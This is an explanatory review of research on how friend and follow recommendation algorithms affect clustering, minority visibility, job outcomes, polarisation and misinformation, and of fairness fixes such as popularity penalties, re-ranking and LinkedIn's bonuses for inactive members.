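How a recommender chooses among friends of friends strongly affects clustering. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, choosing at random lowered clustering, while ranking by Adamic–Adar raised it sharply. Adamic–Adar favours candidates who share many contacts with the user, so each new link closes many triangles at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested five recommenders in simulations. All five tended to close triangles, and all except node2vec favoured accounts with high in-degree.

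Researchers also disagree about whether a new link should replace an old one. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), a user who gains a recommended link drops an existing one at random. This keeps the total number of links constant and limits popular accounts. An account with 100 links appears on ten times as many contact lists as one with ten, so people drop it about ten times as often. For follower counts, adding links without removing any is usually more realistic, because people seldom have to unfollow one account to follow another. Replacement may be a better model of attention, since someone who follows more accounts has less time for each.

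How often the recommender learns from the changed network also matters. In *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026) simulated networks with three groups. They separated people's own tendency to link within their group from the reinforcement added by past interactions and recommendations. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured how strongly the network currently favoured links within groups. The score was 0.75 with a graph neural network trained once and 0.80 when they retrained it halfway through. With node2vec, retraining hardly changed the score, from 0.63 to 0.65. These results concern homophily, so they don't show that retraining would also make popular accounts more popular.

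### A different baseline can reverse the result

The choice of baseline can change the answer even when everyone agrees on how the network works. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* for segregation measured by the share of links between groups.

In a large network with two equal groups, a quarter of links cross between the groups if people are three times as likely to be linked to any given member of their own group as to a member of the other. If two random friends of friends are then connected, their new link crosses between the groups when exactly one of the two links already joining them does, which has a probability of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 37.5%.

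| How the next link forms | Chance that it crosses between groups |
|---|---|
| In the same way as the existing links | 25% |
| Between two random friends of friends | 37.5% |
| Between two random people who aren't linked | 50% |

Closing triangles therefore reduces segregation in the network, but by less than adding random links would. Abebe and colleagues proved that both results hold for large random networks of this kind whenever people favour their own group.

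Even without a recommender, people tend to choose others like themselves, so random links are a poor stand-in for their own choices. Abebe and colleagues also studied a growing network in which newcomers choose some contacts directly and find others through those contacts, which closes triangles. If a quarter of direct choices cross between two groups, and newcomers make all their links directly, 25% of links will cross. If they instead make half their links through existing contacts, and divide their search between the two groups' contacts in the same proportion as their direct choices, the researchers' formula gives 33%. In this model, closing triangles reduces segregation compared with people's own biased choices.

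Aili Asikainen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with another model, in which closing triangles increased segregation. Abebe and colleagues traced the disagreement to a rule in Asikainen's model, which made people favour their own group a second time when deciding whether to link to a friend of a friend. When they removed this second preference, closing triangles reduced segregation.

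Real recommenders probably fall between the two models. Users may prefer suggestions from their own group, and ranking by common neighbours adds another bias. In the example above, two people from the same group share 1.67 times as many contacts on average as two people from different groups, so suggestions from a user's own group would tend to rank higher. The encouraging result for random friends of friends may not apply to the few who reach the top of a list.

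### Feed ranking adds another loop

People also follow accounts after seeing their posts, so feed ranking can affect the network too. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users in a fixed network for 30 days. All users posted at the same average rate and reacted to posts at random. The Gini coefficients below measure how unequally the feeds distributed exposure among the users who wrote the posts.

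| Posts in the feed | Newest first | Most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| From anyone | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Up to 60% from accounts the user follows | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Ranking by popularity greatly increased inequality in both cases, but different people benefited. When posts from anyone could appear, the people who gained were mostly those whose posts happened to get early reactions, regardless of how many connections they had. When the feed gave priority to followed accounts, the best-connected users gained most. The share of the site's users reached by the top 5% by number of connections was about 40 percentage points higher than when the newest posts came first.

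Morini and colleagues also tested collaborative filtering, which showed people posts liked by users with similar tastes. It spread exposure fairly evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.26. ALS is also a form of collaborative filtering, yet in Fabbri and colleagues' simulation it was among the recommenders that concentrated followers fastest. One likely reason is that posts in the feed simulation expired after 36 hours and received random reactions, so no post could build a lasting lead, whereas an account keeps its followers from one round to the next.

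In the fixed network, extra exposure never brings anyone new followers, so half of the feedback loop is missing. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) included this step in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, using the language model GPT-4o mini to simulate 500 users with profiles based on an American election survey. The simulated users could post, repost and follow one another, but the site had no panel of suggested accounts. After 10,000 steps, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers.

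Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such inequality can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic feed doesn't quite support this, because half of it consisted of widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow. When they showed the newest posts from those accounts instead, the Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Popularity ranking therefore caused much of the inequality.

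Recommendations weren't responsible for all of the inequality in follower counts. If the same number of follows had gone to users at random, the Gini coefficient would have been only about 0.2. Reposts probably explain part of the remaining gap, since they show a user's posts to people who don't yet follow that user. Hiding follower and repost counts made little difference, so the simulated users don't seem to have simply copied what others did.

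Language models may choose whom to follow differently from people, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that simulations built on these models are hard to check against real behaviour. But their result is a reason to doubt that removing a "Who to Follow" panel would stop the feedback loop if the feed still ranks posts by popularity.

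## Who is harmed?

Researchers have linked friend and follow recommendations to at least four harms: minorities become less visible, people miss out on jobs, opinions polarise and misinformation spreads further. For recommendations to cause any of these harms, the site has to suggest a skewed set of accounts, enough people have to accept the suggestions for their networks to change, and the change has to leave someone worse off. Only the claim about jobs has evidence from real people at every step.

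| Proposed harm | Skewed suggestions | Changed networks | People worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minorities less visible | Calculated from Instagram data | Modelled | Not studied |
| Missed jobs | Varied at random on LinkedIn | Measured | Measured |
| Polarised opinions | Modelled, plus one small Twitter audit | Modelled, plus the same audit | Modelled |
| More misinformation | Calculated from Twitter data | Modelled | Modelled |

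### The algorithmic glass ceiling

In 2018 Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau argued that recommenders can create an "algorithmic glass ceiling" for some groups. According to The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a blog post about their paper, a lower average counts as a glass ceiling only if the gap between groups also widens at higher levels and isn't explained by differences in relevant qualities.

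The researchers modelled a growing network of red and blue accounts, with red as the minority. Each newcomer makes one link:

1. The newcomer picks an existing account, either at random or by copying one of a random account's links. Copying favours popular accounts.
2. If the two accounts are the same colour, they link.
3. If the colours differ, they link with probability $\rho$. Otherwise the newcomer tries again.

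They then added a recommender. Some links now come from existing accounts, each of which takes a random two-step walk through the network and applies the same colour rule to the account it reaches.

In this model, the number of accounts with $k$ links falls roughly as $k^{-\beta}$, so a group with a higher $\beta$ has fewer very popular accounts. Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, gives the main result for the red group ($R$) and the blue group ($B$), with and without the recommender:

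$$\beta_{rec}(R) > \beta(R) > 3 > \beta(B) > \beta_{rec}(B)$$

Even without a recommender, the minority makes up a smaller share of the accounts with the most links, and the recommender reduces that share further. Suppose a fifth of accounts with ten links belong to the red minority, and the power-law exponents for the minority and majority are 3.1 and 2.9 without the recommender and 3.2 and 2.8 with it. Then about 6% of accounts with 10,000 links would be red without the recommender, and under 2% with it.

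The result requires the red group to be less than half the network and $\rho$ to lie strictly between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is 1, colour does not affect who links to whom, and neither group has an advantage. If $\rho$ is 0, the groups never link to each other, so each has its own highly connected accounts. For values in between, red accounts send many links to blue accounts because there are so many blue accounts, and they get fewer back.

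The recommender adds to this because people's preferences count twice. The walk follows links that already favour blue accounts, and blue users then turn down some of the red accounts it suggests. Abebe and colleagues found that another model concluded that connecting friends of friends increases segregation because preferences counted twice in a similar way. So the strength of the glass ceiling may depend on how much people favour their own group when they respond to suggestions, which Stoica and colleagues assumed and didn't measure.

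### Women on Instagram

The evidence from real data comes from about 550,000 Instagram users, whose activity the researchers collected before the site began suggesting accounts. They linked users by likes and comments, as Stoica notes in a later tutorial, not by follows. They then ran two recommenders on this network themselves. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reports the results:

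| Group of users | Women |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | 54% |
| Linked to at least ten others | 48% |
| Recommended to at least ten others by Adamic–Adar | 36% |
| Recommended to at least ten others by a two-step walk | 30% |

Martineau describes the last three figures as the percentage of women who reached the threshold. They are more likely to be women's share of everyone who reached it, because the figure for men with ten links is 52%, and the women's and men's figures add up to 100%.

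The drop from 48% to 30% probably overstates what the recommender adds, because ten recommendations were much rarer than ten links. Twelve recommendations from the two-step walk seem to have been enough for a place in the top 0.1%, compared with 320 links. The table therefore compares a broad group of users with a much smaller, more popular group, in which women were already scarcer. The Morning Paper describes a steeper decline for recommendations than for links across the whole range, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

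Instagram also isn't a direct test of the theorem, since women were the majority. The researchers attribute the result to unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on other men's photos as on women's, while women were only 1.1 times as likely to do so for other women's photos as for men's. Over many links, this small difference can outweigh an advantage in numbers.

A reader of the blog post objected that people follow accounts for their pictures, so a small difference in quality could produce the same pattern. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much users posted, but that doesn't measure quality. A bigger limitation is that no user saw these recommendations. The study shows whom two simple algorithms would have suggested, but not whether anyone would have accepted the suggestions or whether women would have lost followers, income or anything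 else as a result.

### Why a close-knit minority can gain exposure

Results were less uniform in a larger set of simulations. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara et al., 2022) tested five recommenders on artificial networks with different levels of homophily. Four of the five reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's, but for three of them the median change was close to zero. Only node2vec didn't favour accounts with many followers, and it made follower counts more equal.

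The minority could gain if it was more homophilous than the majority, for example with a homophily score of 0.9 against 0.7, even though people who keep to themselves might be expected to stay hidden.

Suppose 20 of a site's 100 users belong to a minority, and everyone follows the same number of accounts. Of the accounts that majority members follow, 90% also belong to the majority. The site gives each user one suggestion from a two-step walk.

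| Minority members' follows within their group | Minority's share of all follows | Minority's share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 14.8% |
| 80% | 24% | 26.8% |

In the top row, 12 of every 100 follows go from the minority to the majority, and eight go the other way. The second step of the walk repeats this net loss for the minority. In the bottom row, only four go to the majority and eight still go to the minority, so the second step repeats a gain. The rule holds as long as minority members are more likely than majority members to follow minority accounts, as they are in both rows.

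Minority accounts can gain exposure in total without gaining it among majority users. In the bottom row, they make up 66% of the suggestions that minority users see but only 17% of those that majority users see, which is below their 20% share of the site. If the harm is that majority employers or editors never come across minority members, a rise in total exposure could hide it.

Users in Ferrara and colleagues' simulations accepted every suggestion, so the simulated changes are probably larger than a real site would produce over the same number of rounds. The changes may also include some that would have happened without recommendations, a problem Zhang and colleagues find in most such simulations. Stoica's theorem largely avoids this problem by comparing growth with and without a recommender.

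### Do people miss out on jobs?

LinkedIn has run the only large experiments that connect suggestions to a benefit most people would recognise. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* explains that engineers randomly varied how many weak and strong ties "People You May Know" suggested. A tie's strength was measured by how much the two people's connections overlapped.

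Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues analysed two waves of these experiments, covering more than 20 million members. The 2015 wave had over four million participants, almost all in the United States, and was old enough for the researchers to see who later changed jobs. The worldwide 2019 wave had more than 16 million participants but was too recent for that, so they used it mainly to study job applications.

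They counted a job move as passing through a connection if one person joined a company at least a year after the other had reported working there, and the two had been connected for at least a year by then. This doesn't prove that the earlier employee helped, since two accountants in the same city, for example, might end up at the same firm anyway.

Randomisation deals with much of this problem because members didn't choose which version of the recommender they got. Differences in job moves between versions should therefore come from the connections each version led people to make. In the experiments, moderately weak ties produced the most job moves, even though ordinary correlations had linked stronger ties to more moves.

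The chance that a new connection led to a job move rose with the number of contacts the two people shared, peaked at around ten, and then fell. It was well under 1% for any single connection, which is partly why the researchers needed millions of members to detect the pattern. When they measured the strength of a tie by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most likely to lead to a job move.

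*Which Connections Really Help You Find a Job?* (Bojinov, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak as a balance. Someone from a different circle knows about different vacancies, but someone too distant may not know which of them would suit you. The fall after ten may also occur because people who share dozens of contacts are often already colleagues, and people can't move to a company where they already work.

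The peak partly supports friend-of-friend search, since a candidate with some shared contacts was more useful than one with none. But a recommender that sorts by shared contacts ranks a person with 60 above a person with ten, although connecting with the second is more likely to lead to a job. Predicting which invitations people will send and accept could have the same effect, because people readily accept invitations from those they already know. During the experiments, LinkedIn's recommender combined predictions of invitations, acceptances and later engagement, and shared connections were among its most important inputs.

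A member who sees only close contacts could miss out on jobs, but the LinkedIn experiments don't show how many job moves people lose because of the site's normal ranking. They compared versions of a recommender with one another, not with no recommendations at all. They also measured individual moves. If one member gets a job through an acquaintance, another applicant may not get it, so the total number of people in work could stay the same.

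New weak ties led to more job applications overall, especially in industries that used more software or suited remote work. In less digital industries, strong ties led to more applications. A site that promoted weak ties to everybody might help a programmer but do less for a factory worker. But applications are a first step towards a job, and the members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger and keener to find work than others.

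### Do suggestions push opinions apart?

People can end up among others who agree with them without trying to avoid disagreement. This is the main claim of *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, by Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021). They simulated a site that recommends users to each other if they share many contacts, whatever their opinions. Tight-knit communities formed, and each could settle on its own view.

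A 2026 follow-up by Santos and others, *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, sets out the rule. A user $i$ gains a link to candidate $j$ with probability

$$P(i \to j) \propto \left[C_{ij}(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\right]^{\eta}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the number of shared contacts and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise that gives strangers a chance. The exponent $\eta$ controls how much shared contacts matter. Ignoring the noise, someone with four shared contacts is twice as likely to be chosen as someone with two if $\eta$ is 1, and eight times as likely if it is 3.

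After everyone has had a chance to change a contact, everyone's opinion $x_i$ changes too:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = 0.99\,x_i + \frac{0.1}{k_i}\sum_{j}\tanh(0.3\,x_j)$$

The sum covers the user's $k_i$ contacts. The sign of an opinion shows which side of an issue the user is on. Opinions fade by 1% at each step unless contacts keep them up. A user at 2 moves to 2.03 if all their contacts are at 2, and to 1.93 if all their contacts are at −2.

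On a connected network that doesn't change, everyone ends up on the same side. Any lasting division must therefore come from changes in the network, which makes the recommender's role easy to see. But in this model, agreement makes opinions extreme, whether within a community or across a whole society, so the absence of polarisation in a run doesn't make it healthy. If everyone starts at 2, for example, they reinforce one another until they reach about 9.95, close to the maximum of 10.

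The follow-up compares shared contacts with shared opinions as a basis for recommendations. Both divided the network when the recommender relied on them strongly enough, but the threshold was higher for shared contacts, with an exponent above 1. Strong reliance on opinions produced two camps of about the same size, while shared contacts produced one large group and many small ones cut off from it.

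Where the recommender strongly favoured people with similar opinions, adding a weak preference for shared contacts even helped, keeping the network in one piece and making opinions less extreme. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. In its simulations, people who could link only to like-minded friends of friends ended up more polarised, and in more fragments, than people who could link to anyone like-minded. The results may differ because a weak preference for shared contacts still allows links to strangers, while a strict limit to friends of friends prevents them.

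Fragments also form more easily in these models than they would in a real follow network, because every new link replaces an old one.

### Does the network have to be divided already?

Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, tested how much the initial state of a network matters. They simulated networks of 400 people with about 5,500 links, and varied how many people shared their community's opinion and how separate the communities were. They ran each recommender 500 times on each kind of network, under two theories of how people influence one another. In one, people's opinions move closer only if they don't already differ too much. In the other, people share evidence about a question that has a true answer.

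The researchers measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of their contacts. All the recommenders raised this correlation when more than half of people started with their community's opinion and the communities still had plenty of links between them. Recommendations made little difference when opinions were mixed from the start. When communities were already separate, some recommenders reduced echo chambers by suggesting people from further away.

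Recommenders polarise only networks that are already homophilous when polarisation means echo chambers among direct contacts. This limit doesn't apply to the study's other measure, which is higher when random walks through the network rarely cross between the two sides of an issue. Personalised PageRank, a random-walk method, raised this score by about 0.13 in networks with little separation between communities, whether 20% or 80% of people began with their community's opinion. SALSA also raised it from most starting points, while Jaccard similarity usually lowered it slightly.

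The effect on echo chambers was also small compared with the effect of whom people drop. The next table shows how much the correlation, which can lie between −1 and 1, changed for personalised PageRank in networks with little separation. Each range in the table covers the two theories of influence.

| People who start with their community's opinion | A random contact dropped | Contacts who disagree more likely to be dropped |
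|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 to −0.03 | 0.38 to 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.42 to 0.76 |

When simulated users tended to unfollow people who disagreed with them, echo chambers grew sharply, even in networks that started out mixed. If real users behave like this, unfollowing may contribute far more to echo chambers than the suggestion panel does. But in the runs without a recommender, nobody gained or lost contacts, so the comparison attributes every change in the network to the recommender, including changes that people would have made without it.

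An audit of Twitter by Duskin and colleagues partly tests Santos and colleagues' model on a real platform. It found that following suggestions led to dense networks, as the model would predict, but not to more partisan ones. The first result supports the model and the second counts against it, but the audit's 20 automated accounts are weak evidence for either, and automated accounts have no opinions to change.

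Santos and colleagues also simulated people who react to the other side's views, some by moving towards them and others by moving away. Links between people with few shared contacts moderated opinions here too. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, they suggest that small changes to how sites recommend people could have large effects on polarisation. This is true of the model, where the recommender makes every new link. On a site where it makes a fifth of them, small changes would probably have less effect.

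### Can variety spread misinformation?

More varied suggestions can introduce people to accounts that spread misinformation. Tommasel and Menczer (2022), in *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, ran several recommenders on Twitter data about COVID-19 misinformation. According to Duskin and colleagues' summary of the results, recommenders that prioritised diverse connections suggested more misinformation spreaders. The recommenders also had more effect when the spreaders were already well connected.

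A close circle can keep out bad sources as well as good ones. Suppose 5% of a site's accounts spread misinformation, but only 1% of Ana's friends of friends do. Ten suggestions drawn from her friends of friends would include an average of 0.1 accounts that spread misinformation. If the site drew half of the suggestions from all its accounts to add variety, the average would rise to 0.3. For Dan, 20% of whose friends of friends spread misinformation, the same change would lower the average from 2 to 1.25.

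Variety therefore harms Ana and helps Dan, and the overall effect depends on how many users resemble each of them. It also depends on how they respond, since Dan may ignore the better accounts and Ana may recognise the bad ones. Tommasel and Menczer ran "what-if" simulations in which new contacts could change users' behaviour. They concluded that recommenders can affect how spreaders interact with and influence others. These suggestions were simulated, so no actual user started sharing falsehoods because of them.

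Going back to recommending by popularity isn't clearly safer. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, found that recommenders based on popularity or on the network contributed most to the spread of misinformation. They studied recommended news items rather than accounts, so the two results don't contradict each other. A false story can spread further because it is popular, even if the typical popular account is fairly reliable.

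The Twitter audit points to less danger, because suggestions led its Republican accounts to contacts who were less political and posted a smaller share of misleading election claims than real followers' contacts did. A recommender designed to seek variety might have suggested different people.

### Who benefits?

Newcomers have the most to gain from suggestions, because someone who joins a site with no contacts has nothing to read and nobody to talk to. Suggestions can fix both within minutes. Members of small communities may gain too. In the example of the close-knit minority, two-thirds of the suggestions its members saw were for one another. A recent immigrant looking for people who speak the same language might want this, even though it also makes the group harder for others to find.

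Smaller accounts gained followers when Twitter launched "Who to Follow", but the biggest accounts got a larger boost. Whether the owner of a small account is worse off depends on why they want followers. A birdwatcher who wants a few more people to share sightings with is better off, even if a celebrity gains many more followers.

Someone who competes for attention can be harmed by a smaller share, even if their follower count grows. Suppose a photographer's follower count rises by 5%, but those followers now follow 10% more accounts and spend no more time on the site. If they divide their time evenly, the photographer gets about 4.5% less attention than before. Nobody has measured this on Twitter, and people don't divide their time evenly, but the example shows why follower counts alone can't show whether small creators gained or lost.

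Accounts that nobody follows and users who follow nobody get nothing from friend-of-friend suggestions. They need topic-based suggestions, an imported address book or someone willing to introduce them.

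## Can the bias be reduced, and at what cost?

A site can reduce the bias by changing where it looks for candidates, how it scores them or how it orders the final list. When LinkedIn re-ranked its suggestions to help inactive members, those members accepted more invitations, and the total accepted across the site didn't change significantly. But some of its early trials drove people away from the feature, and it hasn't reported whether connections became more evenly spread. Researchers have tested most other methods only on old data.

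### Looking beyond friends of friends

Better ranking can't help an account that the candidate search misses. The simplest remedy is to add a second source of candidates, as Tumblr did with topic-based suggestions.

A wider search can cost a lot of accuracy. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells compared eight recommenders on two samples of about 10,000 Twitter users each, counting a reply, mention or retweet as a link. They hid each user's later links and checked how many of the top ten suggestions matched them. They also measured how many links would run between communities if users accepted all ten suggestions. These are some of the results for the first sample:

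| Recommender | Correct suggestions out of ten | Links between communities (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings learned from past links | 0.63 | 0.155 |
| SALSA | 0.58 | 0.166 |
| Adamic–Adar | 0.51 | 0.149 |
| Most popular accounts for everyone | 0.23 | 0.295 |
| Similar wording in contacts' tweets | 0.16 | 0.165 |
| Random accounts | 0.006 | 0.280 |

Matching by wording found only a quarter as many correct accounts as the embeddings did. The test puts recommenders that suggest unfamiliar accounts at a disadvantage, because it counts a suggestion as correct only if the user later interacted with that account without the recommendation. An account that the user would have liked but didn't find on their own counts as a mistake.

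Suggesting the same popular accounts to everyone produced the most links between communities, because celebrities are outside most users' circles. Reducing the bias towards closely connected accounts can therefore increase the bias towards popular ones, so a site needs to measure the two separately.

### Taking popularity out of the score

A site can penalise popular accounts by dividing the number of common neighbours by a power of the candidate's follower count:

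$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{d_j^{\,b}}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the number of common neighbours, $d_j$ is the candidate's in-degree and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user shares 40 contacts with an account that has 10,000 followers and 10 with an account that has 100.

| Strength of penalty ($b$) | Popular account | Small account | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | Popular |
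| 0.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | Popular |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Small |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.1 | Small |

The order changes at a strength of about 0.3. Like Jaccard similarity, a strong penalty favours tiny accounts. An account whose only follower is one of the user's contacts scores 1 at every strength, so it ties with the small account when $b$ is 0.5 and scores ten times as high when $b$ is 1. The site could require a minimum number of shared contacts, but that would exclude the newest accounts again.

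Residual2vec, which Sadamu Kojaku and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes a similar correction to embeddings. The random walks that node2vec learns from reach popular accounts more often, whatever the user's interests. Residual2vec models the chance that a walk from user $i$ reaches account $j$ as

$$P(i \to j) \propto P_0(i \to j)\, e^{u_i \cdot v_j}$$

where $P_0$ is the chance in a random network in which every account keeps its number of links, and $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the inner product of the two embeddings. The embeddings then have to explain only what popularity doesn't.

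Suppose walks from a user reach the popular account 0.4% of the time and the small one 0.1% of the time, but in the random network they would reach them 0.2% and 0.002% of the time. The walks therefore reach the popular account twice as often as they would in the random network, and the small one 50 times as often. The inner products would be about 0.7 and 3.9 (the natural logarithms of 2 and 50), so the small account would rank first.

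Kojaku and colleagues found that the correction improved link prediction and group detection. But it removes any real preference for popular accounts, such as the one Flickr users showed. A site could restore some of that preference by adding a multiple of $\log d_j$ to the score. In this example, the small account would stay ahead as long as the multiple was below about 0.7.

### Copying what people do unprompted

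Aiello and Barbieri propose training recommenders to suggest links like the ones people make spontaneously. To see whether this was feasible, they tested whether a program could distinguish spontaneous links from recommended ones on Tumblr. They took 100,000 pairs of accounts that would later form a spontaneous link and 100,000 that would form a recommended one. The program used six simple features, including the candidate's in-degree, the number of common neighbours and the age of the user's account.

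It reached an AUC of 0.795, meaning it would rank a random spontaneous link above a random recommended one 79.5% of the time.

A recommender also has to avoid pairs that would never link. When Aiello and Barbieri added 100,000 such pairs, the AUC rose to 0.823. The program rejected about 90% of the recommended and never-linked pairs but recognised only 55% of the spontaneous links. It would therefore have picked out about 55,000 spontaneous links and 20,000 other pairs.

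On a real site, unsuitable candidates are far more common than in this test. If there were 100 for every suitable one and the error rates stayed the same, only about 5% of the accounts the program picked would be suitable. The program might still be useful for reordering a list that another recommender had already narrowed down. Aiello and Barbieri didn't build such a recommender or try one on users, so nobody knows how many good suggestions it would lose.

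Spontaneous behaviour is a reasonable target if the aim is to stop a site from shifting attention towards famous accounts, but it isn't neutral. People favour others like themselves even without an algorithm, and by 2015, years of recommendations had already influenced whom Tumblr users came across.

A recommender that copied spontaneous choices perfectly would also be of little use, since it would suggest only accounts that people were going to follow anyway. Much of a recommender's value comes from connections people would otherwise have missed, such as those with the acquaintances who helped LinkedIn members find jobs. Spontaneous choices are probably more useful as a baseline for checking how far a recommender has shifted attention than as a model for it to copy.

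### Re-ranking to add weak ties

Re-ranking keeps the existing recommender but changes the order of its suggestions. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells took the top 100 accounts for each user from their most accurate recommender and chose ten by maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{accuracy} + \lambda\times\text{diversity}$$

The list stays unchanged when $\lambda$ is 0, and only diversity counts when it is 1. The program works down each user's top ten and swaps an account for one further down the list if that improves the total.

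They defined a weak tie as a link between two communities. One version of the program favoured weak ties, and another also favoured spreading them over many pairs of communities. For example, ten links from a birdwatching club to one football club would count as less diverse than ten links to ten different clubs.

Accuracy fell as diversity rose. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells show the loss only in charts, without stating a number. In the first sample, the original list contained about 0.63 correct suggestions out of ten, and the lowest figure in the charts was above 0.15. The most extreme settings therefore removed no more than about three-quarters of the correct suggestions, and milder settings removed fewer.

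The researchers then simulated how tweets would spread if users accepted all the suggestions. Spreading weak ties over many communities did the most to even out the hashtags people received, but the improvement was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a small gain for a noticeable loss of accuracy, although hashtags are only a rough measure of what people learn from their contacts.

### LinkedIn's changes to "People You May Know"

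Some influencers, executives and recruiters on LinkedIn received so many connection requests that barely relevant updates risked swamping their feeds, according to a company post quoted by Social Media Today. LinkedIn responded by lowering the scores of people who already had many unanswered invitations.

VentureBeat reports that members then sent 1% fewer invitations, but the people who received them visited the site 1% more. LinkedIn says this is because more invitations went to people who had received few, and fewer got lost in influencers' inboxes. Together, its changes halved the number of members who received too many invitations in a week. LinkedIn also added a "Follow" button so that people could still hear from popular members.

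This correction is more precise than penalising popularity, because a well-connected person who answers every invitation keeps their place. LinkedIn could therefore reduce overload without making members' numbers of connections much more equal.

LinkedIn gave qualified frequent and infrequent members equal representation in the suggestions. Infrequent members received 5.44% more invitations and made 4.8% more connections, with no major effect on frequent members.

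LinkedIn used equality of opportunity as one of its standards, which requires suitable candidates from each group to have the same chance of appearing in the list. If 60% of the suitable frequent members reached the list but only 40% of the suitable infrequent ones did, LinkedIn would adjust the scores until the rates matched. OECD's *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)* describes LinkedIn's software for making such adjustments after a model has produced its scores.

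The effect of equal treatment depends on who counts as qualified. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) discusses a job search in which the baseline share of women is 20%. Raising their share above that might be justified if women had faced barriers to qualifying, but it would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender. Similarly, someone may look like a poor friend suggestion only because earlier recommendations left them with few connections, and treating qualified members equally wouldn't correct that.

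### A personal bonus for inactive members

Acharya, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace*, describe a more ambitious change at LinkedIn. The existing recommender scored a possible connection as

$$s = p\,\big(1 + q\,(1 + 2.8\,r)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the viewer sends an invitation, $q$ is the probability that the other person accepts it and $r$ is the estimated value of the connection. The new version adds a personal bonus, $\lambda_j$, for each inactive member it promotes:

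$$s = p\,\big(1 + \lambda_j + q\,(1 + 2.8\,r)\big)$$

Suppose an active member has $p = 0.10$, $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, which gives a score of 0.22. An inactive member with $p = 0.08$, $q = 0.4$ and $r = 0.5$ scores 0.16. A bonus of 1 raises the inactive member's score to 0.24, which puts them first. The bonus adds more to the score when the viewer is likely to send an invitation, so it mostly promotes inactive members to viewers who would find them relevant.

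LinkedIn calculates the bonuses by solving a very large optimisation problem. It maximises the total score while trying to ensure that each selected inactive member can expect at least one invitation and that no viewer sees too many inactive members. The bonus is large for members who are hard to get invitations for and zero for those who would receive enough anyway.

Several attempts failed before this worked. Moving random inactive members up the list gave inconsistent results, and adding a score for keeping people on the site didn't make more people stay. In the first trial of the bonuses, LinkedIn saved the highest value it had calculated for each person on any day. After about ten days, more than half of the inactive members outranked every active member. Viewers lost interest in sending invitations, and the number accepted fell in every group.

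In a later trial, LinkedIn limited the calculation to five inactive members per list for inactive viewers and ten for active viewers. Invitations to inactive members rose by up to 900%, while the rate of accepted invitations for active members fell by up to 30%.

The strict limit caused so much promotion because LinkedIn's live ranking used the bonuses but didn't enforce the limit. In the calculation, a stricter limit made it harder to find everyone an invitation, so the bonuses came out larger.

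LinkedIn then tried limits of 15, 18, 20 and 25. The two lowest limits slightly reduced total accepted invitations, so LinkedIn chose 20. In the final experiment, accepted invitations rose by 4.64% among inactive members who visited at least once every six months and by 1.95% among those who visited at least once every three months. The total across all members didn't change significantly. LinkedIn rolled the system out to most of its 850 million members.

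The effects on later activity were much smaller. The number of active users rose by 0.14% in the first group and 0.06% in the second, which could still be worthwhile on such a large site. LinkedIn chose whom to promote partly by how likely they were to respond, so the people hardest to bring back may have gained nothing.

Inactive members aren't the same as unpopular ones, although many had less than a tenth as many connections as the average active member. Acharya and colleagues don't report whether the system made the number of connections more equal across the site.

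### How LinkedIn measures inequality in its experiments

Comparing averages can't answer that question, because a change can raise the average by helping only the people who are already ahead. In 2020 LinkedIn staff proposed adding the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, define it for $n$ users with values $x_i$, such as visits or job applications, as

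$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}$$

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The number $\varepsilon$, which can't be 1 in this formula, sets how much weight inequality gets. Suppose two versions of a recommender each bring four users 18 new connections, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5:

| Version | New connections | Average | Atkinson index |
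|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 9 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 16 | 4.5 | 0.50 |

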